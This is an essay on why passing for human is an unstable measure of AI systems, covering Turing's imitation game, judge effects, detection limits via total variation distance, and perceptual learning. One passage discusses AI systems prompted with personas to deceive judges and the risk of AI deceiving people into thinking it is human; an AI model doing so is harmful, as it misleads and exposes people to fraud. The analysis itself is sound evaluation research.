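# Why human indistinguishability is an unstable target for evaluating AI systems

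## What it means for a machine to pass for human

An AI system passes for human when people who read its output or talk with it cannot tell that output from a person's. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test around 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think, and researchers still run versions of it on new AI systems. The result is usually called indistinguishability, which means that a specified group of judges, under specified conditions, does no better than chance at telling AI output from human output. A judge can be a layperson, an experienced reader, a statistical program or another AI model.

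The definition has to mention the judges because the same text can fool one judge but not another, as Rathi, Bergen and Jones found in *Judging the Judges* (2025). In their experiment, students held short text chats with either a fellow student or an AI, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, and decided which it was. Other students from the same pool then read the transcripts and made their own judgments. A reader agreed with the original judge only 68% of the time. One judge was completely certain that GPT-4o was a person because it wrote "hbu" and "prob". The experimenters had told the model to write informally and make spelling mistakes, and a reader who knew that would have ignored the abbreviations. Another judge, equally certain, took a human for an AI, partly because the human claimed to have brought chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving dinner with friends.

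### Turing's game and his remarks about the judge

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help him. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. People now call the machine version the Turing test, and the two parties who answer the interrogator's questions are the witnesses.

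Turing's standard here compares the interrogator's error rate in the game with the machine to the error rate in the game with the man. Many people instead remember a forecast from later in the paper. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, after 33% of the judges took it for human. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers had turned a prediction into a pass mark. They add that the chatbot played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its poor answers. If so, the 33% partly reflects what the judges expected of a boy writing in a foreign language.

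In a discussion broadcast by the BBC in January 1952, Turing described a revised version of the test in which a jury questions a single hidden party. According to the summary of Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party really is a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing also said that the jury "should not be expert about machines". *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) quotes this phrase from the published transcript and connects it with the average interrogator in Turing's 1950 version of the test.

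The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing made a second forecast in the broadcast: it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The fifty years he forecast in the earlier paper was for a much easier task, misleading an average person three times in ten after five minutes, so the two forecasts don't conflict.

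*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives two reasons for excluding experts as judges. Turing thought that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour are not much inclined to see intelligence in it, so he expected experts to explain away whatever the machine did. Ordinary judges would also show when general opinion about machines had changed, which experts might be too close to the subject to notice. However, excluding experts makes the test somewhat easier for the machine, as *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) acknowledges.

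The restriction's meaning also changes over time. Temtsin and colleagues followed it by excluding people with a background in computer science or philosophy from their machine game. But a student of any subject who uses a chatbot every day has seen more machine-written conversation than anyone in the BBC studio had. It is unclear whether such a student counts as "expert about machines", and the answer may decide whether a system passes.

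### The test formats

Experimenters now use three arrangements. In a two-party test, the judge questions one witness and decides whether it is a human or an AI, much as Turing's jury did in 1952. In a three-party test, the judge questions a human and an AI at the same time and must pick the human, as in the 1950 paper. In a reading test, the judge reads a finished text, such as an article or a transcript, and gives a verdict without being able to ask questions.

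Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person instead of with a mental picture of how people write. The judge also knows that exactly one witness is human, whereas in a two-party test a judge can call every witness human. But a five-minute limit helps the machine, since the judge has to split the time between two conversations. Temtsin and colleagues think such limits may explain some of the reported passes. When they removed the limit, only one interrogator misidentified GPT-4-Turbo in 37 games.

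Readers can't follow up a suspicious answer or notice how long it took, but this put them at only a small disadvantage in the student experiment. They were right 60% of the time and live judges 64%, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. Reading tests are especially useful for studying decay, meaning a fall over time in how often the same output, or the same system, passes for human, because the text stays fixed. An experimenter can show this year's article to new judges in five years, and any change in the verdicts must then come from the judges or from what they compare it with. Live tests are harder to repeat. Temtsin and colleagues recount that when Jones and Bergen wanted to run a longer version of their three-party test, OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they had to use GPT-5 instead.

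### How to count a pass

Suppose that a judge in a two-party test meets 100 AI witnesses and 100 human ones. The table shows invented results for three judges.

| Judge | AI witnesses called AI | Humans called AI | True positive rate | False positive rate | Pass rate of the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Calls everyone human | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
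| Suspicious of everyone | 90 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The true positive rate is the share of AI witnesses that the judge correctly calls AI. The false positive rate is the share of humans that the judge wrongly calls AI. The pass rate is the share of AI witnesses that the judge calls human, so it equals 100% minus the true positive rate. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In a reading test, the same measures apply to texts.

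The second judge calls all 200 witnesses human, which is right for the 100 humans and wrong for the 100 AI witnesses. That is 50% accuracy, the same as tossing a coin. The third judge also scores 50%, but calls only 10 of the humans and 10 of the AI witnesses human. Neither judge can tell AI from human, yet the AI's pass rate is 100% with the second judge and 10% with the third. A pass rate therefore means little until one knows how often the same judge calls real humans human.

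With equal numbers of AI and human witnesses, the relation between the measures is simple:

accuracy = 1/2 + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

For the attentive judge, this gives 1/2 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.8. The result depends only on the gap between the two rates. The largest gap any judge could achieve is the total variation distance, which depends only on the AI and human output.

Accuracy can mislead when a study has unequal numbers of AI and human witnesses. The student experiment had 395 games with AI witnesses and 221 with humans. Someone who called every witness an AI would have been right in 395 of 616 games, or 64%, the same accuracy as the live judges. But the judges were better at telling AIs from humans. They correctly identified 60% of the AI witnesses and mistook 29% of the humans for AIs, whereas calling every witness an AI would misidentify every human. Accuracy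 alone doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to ask for both rates when a study reports only accuracy.

Three-party tests use the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the AI as the human. The judge must pick one of the two witnesses, so the win rate and the judge's accuracy add up to 100%, and guessing produces a win rate of about 50%. Bored or careless judges produce the same number. To check that judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Its win rate was only 23%, so the judges were at least attentive enough to notice a weak imitation.

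A win rate far above 50% means that something in the conversations distinguished the model from the humans, but interrogators misread it. When GPT-4.5 had a persona prompt (an instruction that gives a model a particular human character and way of speaking), interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games against real people. This is an impressive pass, but interrogators who had reversed every verdict in those games would have been right 73% of the time. They could not simply have adopted the reverse rule, because they did not know which system they faced and the rule would have failed against ELIZA. Still, their mistake came from a false idea of how humans write in a chat window, which people can correct.

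### Three claims that people rest on a pass

Turing himself called success in the game a criterion for thinking. Jack Copeland stresses in his introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004) that a criterion is weaker than a definition. A machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail at once, so success is arguably sufficient for thinking, though not necessary. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass without thinking, by looking up every reply in a huge table. Copeland replies that nobody could build such a machine that answered in a reasonable time, and that Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world.

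Philosophers disagree about what the judge contributes to this claim. James Moor treats a pass as evidence that the machine is intelligent, which poor performance in later games can outweigh. So if a system stops fooling people, we have reason to doubt the earlier verdict. Proudfoot rejects this reading in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", and she concludes that for him the observer's response is part of what makes a machine intelligent. On her reading, there was no fact independent of observers for the first judges to get wrong. She may well be right about what Turing meant, but someone who runs a test to learn about a machine needs something closer to Moor's view.

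Jones and Bergen put more weight on a second claim, that the system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. The relevant judges are the people who would deal with the system, over the time they would deal with it. A five-minute conversation with a stranger is weak evidence that a system could replace a colleague unnoticed, because coworkers would have months to learn how it talks.

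A pass can also support the claim that a system can deceive people into believing it is human. Jones and Bergen mention the dangers of manipulating individuals and spreading misinformation, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the test could serve as a "red flag" for them. Even a short-lived pass matters for this claim, because a fraudster needs only a victim who has not yet learned the signs. A test could easily underestimate how often a system would deceive victims, because judges, unlike victims, are warned that they may be talking to an AI.

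### The machine, the judge and the date

Turing saw the difficulty before his 1950 paper. In a 1948 report, which both Gonçalves and Proudfoot quote, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One man might see intelligence in a machine where another sees none, because the second man "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". The first man could also learn those rules within a few months and stop seeing intelligence in the same machine.

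When an AI system passes for human, the result may depend on the judges and the date of the test as well as on the machine. The date matters because judges gain experience and because the human writing they use for comparison changes. If a pass depends mostly on the machine, the same output should keep fooling new judges at about the same rate, but if it depends mostly on the judges, that rate should fall as people see more of what such machines write.

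## Why the result depends on the judge

We can start with the best possible judge to find out how much of a pass comes from the machine and how much from the judges. Suppose that for some task, such as writing a 300-word film review, an AI system has some probability of producing each possible text, and so do human reviewers. This gives two probability distributions over the same texts. A judge is a rule that labels each text as AI or human. Most people couldn't state their rule, but their verdicts define one.

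### The best possible judge

Let A stand for all the texts that a particular judge would call AI. The judge's true positive rate is the probability that the AI system produces a text in A, and the false positive rate is the probability that a human does. If half of the texts come from each source, accuracy depends only on the difference between these two rates, so the best judge is the one whose A makes it as large as possible. Each text in A adds its probability under the AI distribution to that difference and subtracts its probability under the human one. So the judge should put a text in A if the AI system is more likely than a human to write it, and should otherwise leave it out. The resulting difference is the total variation distance, or TV, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that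 the two distributions give to any event. Putting it into the formula for accuracy gives

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

The best judge is right half the time when the TV is 0, 60% of the time when it is 0.2, and always when it is 1, because then no text could come from both sources. Tossing a coin in doubtful cases doesn't help, because the judge is then only switching between several rules, none of which is better than the best one.

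Reaching the limit requires knowing both distributions, and real readers know at most a few things about them. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 12% of AI texts and 4% of human texts (the numbers are invented). A reader who has noticed this, and calls a text AI whenever it contains the phrase, is right about 12% of the AI texts and 96% of the human ones, or 54% of an even mix. Nobody who looks only at this phrase could do better. But the full texts may differ in many other ways, and a second reader who has noticed some of them might be right about 70% of the same texts.

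In a live test, the judge also affects the result by choosing the questions, because a human and an AI may answer one question alike and another quite differently. A judge who asks good questions increases the difference between the distributions of human and AI answers before having to classify any of them.

### How much text the judge sees

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used total variation distance to derive a limit on automatic detectors. They measured a detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They proved that for every detector

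AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of about 0.55 or more. A teacher who wants to catch 90% of AI essays while accusing only 1% of honest students needs a TV of at least 0.89, because no judge's true and false positive rates can differ by more than TV.

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection will get harder as models improve. This needs an extra assumption, that better models come closer to the distribution of human text, and their evidence for it is fairly thin. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-symbol sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks came closer to the data. In another, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To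 make the calculation manageable, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated distance shrank as the models grew, but this method misses every difference within a group, so the true distance may be larger and need not shrink in the same way. GPT-2 also learned only to continue web text. Developers train today's chatbots further to give answers that people prefer, which may move their output away from ordinary human writing.

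Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but point out that it applies to a single sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between a collection of AI posts and an equally large collection of human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless single AI and human posts have identical distributions. In their formula, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single posts roughly quadruples that number.

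The phrase that occurs in 12% of AI texts and 4% of human texts shows how this works. Suppose that the judge now has 25 independent texts from one source, and calls the source AI if the phrase occurs in at least two of them. The probability that an AI source reaches two is

1 − 0.88²⁵ − 25 × 0.12 × 0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.82

and the probability that a human source does is

1 − 0.96²⁵ − 25 × 0.04 × 0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.26

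The judge's accuracy is therefore 1/2 + (0.82 − 0.26)/2, or about 78%. A cut-off of two is best for 25 texts, since a cut-off of one gives 66% and three gives 76%. The table also shows the result for 100 texts.

| Texts from one source | Call it AI if the phrase occurs in at least | AI sources called AI | Human sources called AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 text | 12% | 4% | 54% |
| 25 | 2 texts | 82% | 26% | 78% |
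| 100 | 8 texts | 92% | 5% | 94% |

A judge who sees 100 texts from the same source can notice patterns that a judge who sees only one would miss, even if both know the same amount about AI writing. Passing a test on single short texts is therefore weak evidence that a system would also pass with people who read a lot of its output.

These figures depend heavily on the texts being independent. Suppose instead that 12% of AI accounts and 4% of human accounts use the phrase in every text, and the rest never use it. The first text then reveals everything that the other 24 could, and accuracy stays at 54%. Real writers fall somewhere between these extremes. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, though this requires more of them, and they still assume that the texts fall into groups that are independent of each other. The earlier *Limits of Detecting Text Generated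 by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) also treats detection as a test between two distributions, and notes that independent samples make the task easier than real text does. Calculations like the one above are therefore best read as optimistic.

In experiments with news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. When they gave a simple classifier based on word counts two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores followed normal distributions, a second independent passage would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence probably contributed.

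### Judges who are reliably wrong

Accuracy can also fall well below 50%, as it did for the interrogators who picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. Such a result is not indistinguishability, because reversing the verdicts would make most of them right. For instance, if a large panel is right only 27% of the time in a reading test with equal numbers of AI and human texts, it has separated the two kinds of text fairly well but mislabeled them, and TV must be at least 0.46.

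The student experiment by Rathi and colleagues contains a milder case. The students who read transcripts recognised real humans as human 73% of the time. The table shows how often they called each of four AI witnesses human, and how accurate they would be if half the witnesses were human and half were that AI.

| AI witness | Called human | Accuracy | Accuracy with all verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
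| ELIZA | 12% | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 30% | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, told to be moody and sarcastic | 64% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, told to write informally and make mistakes | 84% | 44.5% | 55.5% |

Readers took the informal version of GPT-4o for a human more often than they did real humans. The reasons they gave help explain this, since they often called a witness an AI because its tone was too formal or its grammar too perfect, and a model told to be sloppy doesn't have those faults. Their idea of how an AI writes fit GPT-4o with minimal instructions quite well but misled them about the informal version.

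Reversing the verdicts would have helped with only one of these four witnesses. Readers would have gained 11 percentage points against the informal GPT-4o and lost 61 against ELIZA. Someone would also have to discover that the verdicts were wrong before reversing them. Rathi and colleagues gave the readers no feedback until the end, and the readers' accuracy did not improve across 50 transcripts.

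A small panel may also be wrong by bad luck. Three correct verdicts out of 11 is 27%, and people who guess do that badly or worse about one time in nine. Even a large panel's mistakes prove only that some difference exists, not what it is, and the developer might remove it by changing the persona.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

Cryptographers have a precise way to say that two things look the same to some observers but not to others. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) wanted an encryption method that would prevent an eavesdropper who intercepts one of two known messages from working out which it is. Their eavesdropper, or "line-tapper", is a circuit of limited size that receives the encrypted message and outputs 0 or 1. It distinguishes the two messages if it outputs 1 noticeably more often for one than for the other. The direction of the difference doesn't matter,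 so a line-tapper that reliably guesses wrong has still broken the encryption.

Andrew Yao then applied the idea to randomness (Goldwasser, *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*). A source of bits is pseudorandom if no efficient program can tell its output from a series of coin tosses. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of its input. *Randomness, Interactive Proofs and Zero-Knowledge* (Goldreich, 1987) describes such notions as "subjective to the capabilities of the observer".

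The same approach works for any class of judges. The measure is the largest absolute difference between the true and false positive rates of any judge in the class. If the class contains every possible rule, this equals the total variation distance (TV). A smaller class may give a smaller value, and if that value is close to zero, no judge in the class can reliably distinguish AI output from human output.

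The two numbers can differ greatly. A program that stretches 1,000 random bits into 2,000 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A judge with unlimited time could list them all and almost always tell the program's output from coin tosses, so the TV is nearly 1. But if one-way functions (which are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, some programs of this kind produce output that no efficient judge can tell from coin tosses once the strings are long enough. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, though Goldwasser describes this as an assumption.

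A panel in a Turing test is a much weaker class of judges than the cryptographer's class, which contains every efficient program, including those nobody has written yet. An eavesdropper who studies the problem for ten years is still in the cryptographer's class and gains no advantage. A panel of students contains only the rules those students use during the test. If one of them later learns something about how the system writes, they start using a new rule, and the old result no longer covers them.

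A panel's accuracy is also an average, whereas the cryptographer looks for the single best judge. If half the members are right 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the panel scores 50%. But every member's verdicts still carry information about which is the AI, so it would be a mistake to say that those people can't distinguish it from a human.

### Block's objection

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objected that the Turing test inherits the weaknesses of its judges. A very perceptive judge might fail an intelligent machine because it has a "machinish style", while a gullible judge might pass a mindless one. His example of a mindless program is ELIZA, which looks for key words and returns a prepared reply, so a sentence about the user's father produces a question about him. Weizenbaum, who wrote it, found that his secretary wanted to talk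 to it in private. Whether such a program fools people depends on how suspicious they are and on their "sophistication about machines". Block thinks it silly to let the nature of intelligence depend on such traits in the judge.

Block's later essay *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum in which five of the ten judges classified a variant of ELIZA as human. The rules forbade tricky questions. Block, who was one of the referees, admits that they didn't enforce the rule, but most of the judges knew too little about computers to know how to ask such a question. One judge nearly exposed the program by accident by ending a remark with "aren't you?" The program, which swaps "you" and "me" mechanically, replied with a garbled sentence. A judge who knew about this weakness could have exposed the program with one message.

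Versions of ELIZA have done worse since then, and one scored 12% in the student experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the programs and rules differed and ten judges is a very small sample. Still, the lower scores are consistent with people having since learned more about machines.

Block objects to defending the test by specifying who the judges must be, for example people who are moderately knowledgeable about computers and good at thinking about thinking. He takes Turing to have wanted a definition of intelligence that uses no mental terms, and "good at thinking" is a mental term. He adds that if we trust such judges so much, we might as well ask them directly which witnesses think, and even the best of them could be wrong.

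This argument seems right against defining intelligence by the test, but it has little force against an evaluator who only wants to know whether a particular group of people can tell a system from a human. The evaluator can name the group, and wants the result to reflect how gullible its members are.

Ordinary people now know far more about machines than Turing's jury would have, so a useful description of the judges has to include their experience with machines. An evaluator could, for example, recruit only people who have never read a chatbot's output. This would keep the judges' experience the same from year to year, but such people would become harder to find and less like the system's actual users. The evaluator therefore probably can't keep the judges' experience constant and the judges representative for long.

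### When a pass can decay

Judges can get better at telling AI from human output only if the two still differ in a way the judges can learn. If the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0, every judge's true positive rate equals their false positive rate. If judges grew more suspicious, they might call the AI human less often, but they would also call humans human less often, by the same amount. Neither training nor larger samples would help them tell the two apart.

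The size of the difference between the sources also limits how much judges can improve. If judges are right about 52% of single texts and the total variation distance (TV) between the sources is 0.1, practice could raise their accuracy to 55% at most. To do better, they would need to read more text from each source.

A difference can be large enough to matter and still be hard to learn. If a reader receives correctly labeled texts and counts a phrase that occurs in 12% of AI texts and 4% of human ones, they would need about 90 texts of each kind before the expected difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. That assumes the reader already suspects this phrase, out of the thousands they might have counted. Without labels, they might notice that some texts contain the phrase but never find out which source uses it more often.

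Pseudorandom strings are the extreme case, where an enormous difference exists but no efficient learner can find it. The differences between AI and human writing are probably easier to find. Developers don't build language models to hide every difference behind a hard mathematical problem, and researchers who measure style find differences in features as ordinary as word frequency. A person could learn to notice such features from enough examples labeled as AI or human.

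## How people learn to see differences they first missed

Psychologists use the term perceptual learning for a lasting improvement, through experience, in the ability to notice differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) cites William James's example of a person who learns to tell by taste whether a certain wine came from the upper or lower half of the bottle. The two halves once tasted the same to that person, although the difference was already there. Most experiments use shapes, colours and sounds, so applying their results to prose is an inference.

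### What experience adds

In the 1950s, psychologists disagreed about what changes when perception improves. One view was that the senses provide little information and the learner adds memories and associations to it. Gibson and Gibson (1955), in *Perceptual Learning*, argued that the information is there from the start and that the learner learns to respond to more of it. They described this as "differentiating previously vague impressions" (quoted in Walent, 1963, *The effect of exposure conditions on the perceptual learning*).

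The Gibsons' best-known experiment used scribbles shaped like coils. People studied one scribble briefly, then had to tell it from others that differed in the number of turns, width or orientation. *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills* (Diamond, 2018) reports that children aged 6 to 8 were less accurate than children aged 9 to 11, who were less accurate than adults. With repeated presentations, people came to distinguish the original from all the others, although nobody told them when they were right. If the Gibsons' view also holds for prose, the texts may already contain everything a judge needs to tell AI from human writing, even when the judge sees no difference.

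Recognising an AI is harder in one respect than recognising a scribble, because the judge must also know which kind of text is which. Eleanor Gibson's outdoor experiments help to separate seeing a difference from knowing how to label it. *Eleanor Jack Gibson* (Spelke, 2023) describes how Gibson asked Air Force recruits to judge distances on large open fields at Cornell University. The recruits compared distances accurately from the beginning, and feedback made no difference. Their estimates in yards were inaccurate at first but improved with feedback, which taught them to attach the right numbers to what they could already see. Labelled examples could similarly teach a reader who already notices a difference in style which style is the AI's.

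### How the learning works

Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, reviewed the later research and sorted it by mechanism. In one mechanism, people shift their attention towards useful features. In one of his own experiments, people learned to sort squares into categories by one property while a second was irrelevant. Afterwards they were better at telling apart squares that differed in the relevant property, especially near the category boundary.

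People can also stop attending to differences they have no use for. At two months, infants distinguish some speech sounds that their native language treats as the same, but at ten months they no longer do. By analogy, someone who never needs to know who wrote a text might read thousands of AI texts and learn little about how they differ from human ones.

After people practise looking for a particular letter, it still catches their attention when they later have to ignore it. A reader who has learned a tell (a feature that occurs at different rates in AI and human writing) may therefore keep noticing it after newer AI systems have stopped producing it.

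With experience, people can also learn to distinguish properties that they at first perceive as one. Adults find it hard to attend to a colour's brightness without also attending to its saturation, which is roughly how vivid it is. But after learning categories in which only saturation mattered, people became more sensitive to differences in saturation. Perhaps readers who have only a vague feeling that a text is stilted could similarly learn to check separate properties, such as sentence length and word choice.

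The opposite process, which Goldstone calls unitization, combines several parts into one larger unit. Shiffrin and Lightfoot had people search for a target distinguishable from the other items only by a combination of three line segments. After 20 practice sessions, extra items slowed people down much less, and response times had improved fivefold. But practice doesn't always have this effect. In Treisman and Gelade's experiment, people searched for letters with a particular combination of colour and shape, and other letters interfered with the search about as much after 1,664 trials as at the start.

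People also remember whole examples. Doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they have seen, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with the disease. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise its writing because it resembles a reply they remember, without being able to name any general feature of it.

### One minute of instruction

Telling newborn male chicks from females is a standard example of a skill that takes years to learn. Egg producers want to remove the males before spending money on their feed, but visible differences such as the comb appear only after about a month. A professional sexer opens the chick's cloaca, the opening under its tail, and looks for a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals look at each chick for about half a second and sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of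 chicken sexing* that experts say they often have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers were seeing. Biederman had puzzled over published pictures of the two sexes on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference. The researchers then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

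They then asked 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing to classify 18 of these pictures, nine of each sex, as male or female. Afterwards, half of these people spent about a minute reading a sheet that described where the bump was and said that males look round "like a ball or watermelon" and females look pointed or flat. They then classified the same pictures again in a new order. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, also took the test. The pictures came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types, so the researchers also calculated how each group would score if each type appeared as often as it does in real flocks.

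| Group | Accuracy on the 18 pictures | Expected accuracy with types as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Beginners after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice with the test doesn't explain the improvement. People who took it twice without instruction scored 59% and then 54%, though they were an imperfect control group because they came from a different university. After the instruction, the pictures that the beginners found hard were also much closer to those that the professionals found hard, with the correlation rising from 0.21 to 0.82. The beginners were apparently using much the same feature as the professionals.

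A minute of reading taught the beginners only part of what the professionals had learned in 24 years of work. The professionals had never seen pictures of chick genitals, and on a live chick they can change the pressure of their fingers to make the shape clearer. Some of the pictures were also misleading, and all five professionals got the same female wrong. They estimated their best accuracy on the job at over 99%, and no beginner could have matched that without also learning to handle the birds.

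The experiment does show that naming the right feature can replace a lot of the practice needed to find it. The professionals said they had needed six weeks to three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had sorted live birds while an expert checked the results, and had tried to learn dozens of types for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that long practice is useful mainly for the rare types in which the usual difference isn't visible. Those types mattered at one hatchery in the 1960s because it paid a sexer one cent for each correct chick and deducted 35 cents for each mistake.

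A widely read article about a real tell could therefore make an AI system stop passing as human much sooner than ordinary exposure would. But the chick's bump is an unusually good feature, and a phrase that is merely more common in AI texts than in human ones would help much less. Biederman and Shiffrar also argue that people easily see whether a line is straight or curved but are slow and inaccurate at judging how long or how curved it is. If something similar holds for reading, a reader could learn to spot a particular phrase from one sentence of instruction but would find it harder to notice that ordinary words occur slightly too often.

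Instruction doesn't always help. Goldstone cites an experiment in which tasting beers improved people's ability to tell them apart, but learning more words for beer flavours did not. He also leaves open whether a page of instructions can change perception itself. The beginners could presumably see round and pointed shapes before the experiment, and may only have learned which shape goes with which sex. The answer hardly matters for evaluating AI, because the judge's verdicts improve either way.

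### Feedback, transfer and duration

The scribble experiment shows that people can learn without feedback, and Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Perceptual Learning*, confirm that this happens under a wide range of conditions. But exposure alone does not reliably produce learning. In an early experiment by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, rats that grew up with shapes in their cages later learned more quickly to choose between those shapes. Walent reports that later experiments often failed to find this advantage, for example when the shapes were painted on a background instead of cut out. Learning is usually faster when learners must give different labels or responses to the things they are comparing. This may help explain why the students who read 50 chat transcripts without feedback did not get better at recognising AIs.

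What people learn can also be surprisingly specific. In one common task, people judge whether one of two lines is slightly displaced from the other. They improve greatly with practice, but the improvement often disappears when the experimenter turns the lines from horizontal to vertical or shows them to a different part of the eye. The recruits' training in judging distance, by contrast, carried over to a new place and to judging the size of objects. Goldstone suggests that learning transfers less when it changes the earliest stages of perception. Judging prose probably depends mostly on later stages, which is some reason to expect more transfer than with lines.

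Training with varied examples tends to take longer but produces better results on new ones. Japanese doesn't distinguish the sounds "r" and "l", and Japanese speakers find the difference hard to hear. Lively and colleagues taught it to them using natural words from many different speakers and immediate feedback, and the learners could then apply it more generally. A judge who has practised on several AI systems would therefore probably cope better with an unfamiliar system than a judge who has practised on only one.

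There is less evidence about how long the learning lasts. Goldstone reports that seeing something once can make it easier to identify at least three weeks later. Eleanor Gibson held that perceptual learning is permanent, and in her early work people who had learned to distinguish a set of shapes could still tell them apart while learning new names for them. Biederman and Shiffrar tested their beginners immediately after the instruction, so their results don't show what the beginners remembered a month later. None of this shows that a judge trained today will still perform well after several years without practice, although people who use chatbots regularly get that practice anyway.

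### The forged Vermeers

Art experts once failed to see a difference that later seemed obvious. In the 1930s and early 1940s, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold several of his own pictures as lost works by Vermeer. Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, declared one a masterpiece in 1937, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. The deception ended only after Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren in 1945 for selling a supposed Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and he confessed that he had painted it.

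In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that even laypeople could by then recognise a van Meegeren and wondered how any expert had been fooled. He attributed the change to the pictures available for comparison, not to better eyesight. The experts had compared each new picture with the accepted Vermeers, and every forgery they accepted joined that group and made the next one look more plausible. After van Meegeren confessed, people could separate his forgeries from the real Vermeers and compare the two groups, which made the differences easy to see.

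Goodman's explanation fits the experiments on labels well, but the case is weak evidence by itself. He did not describe a blind test, and people who know a picture is forged may overestimate how easily they would have spotted the forgery.

Goodman's main argument concerns a harder case, in which a viewer has an original painting and a perfect copy side by side and can't see any difference, though laboratory tests show which is which. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* attributes to Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler the view that the difference then has no aesthetic importance, because discovering a forgery doesn't change how the picture looks. Goodman replies that what a person can see just by looking depends on practice and training as well as eyesight, as Allesøe explains in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*. A viewer who sees no difference today therefore can't conclude that they, or anyone else,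 will never see one. Knowing that the pictures differ also gives the viewer a reason to keep looking, and this looking is practice for telling them apart later.

One can accept this reasoning about what people may learn to see without agreeing that it settles the aesthetic question. But it doesn't prove that anyone will learn to see the difference. Two canvases always differ physically in some way, whereas an AI system could in principle produce texts with exactly the same probabilities as human writers, and then there would be no difference to learn.

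### Where the comparison with forgery fails

Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers don't change, and he has made no new ones since he died in 1947. Whatever people have learned about them will remain true. The same is true of existing AI texts, such as the articles in an old reading test, and of an AI system that its developer leaves unchanged.

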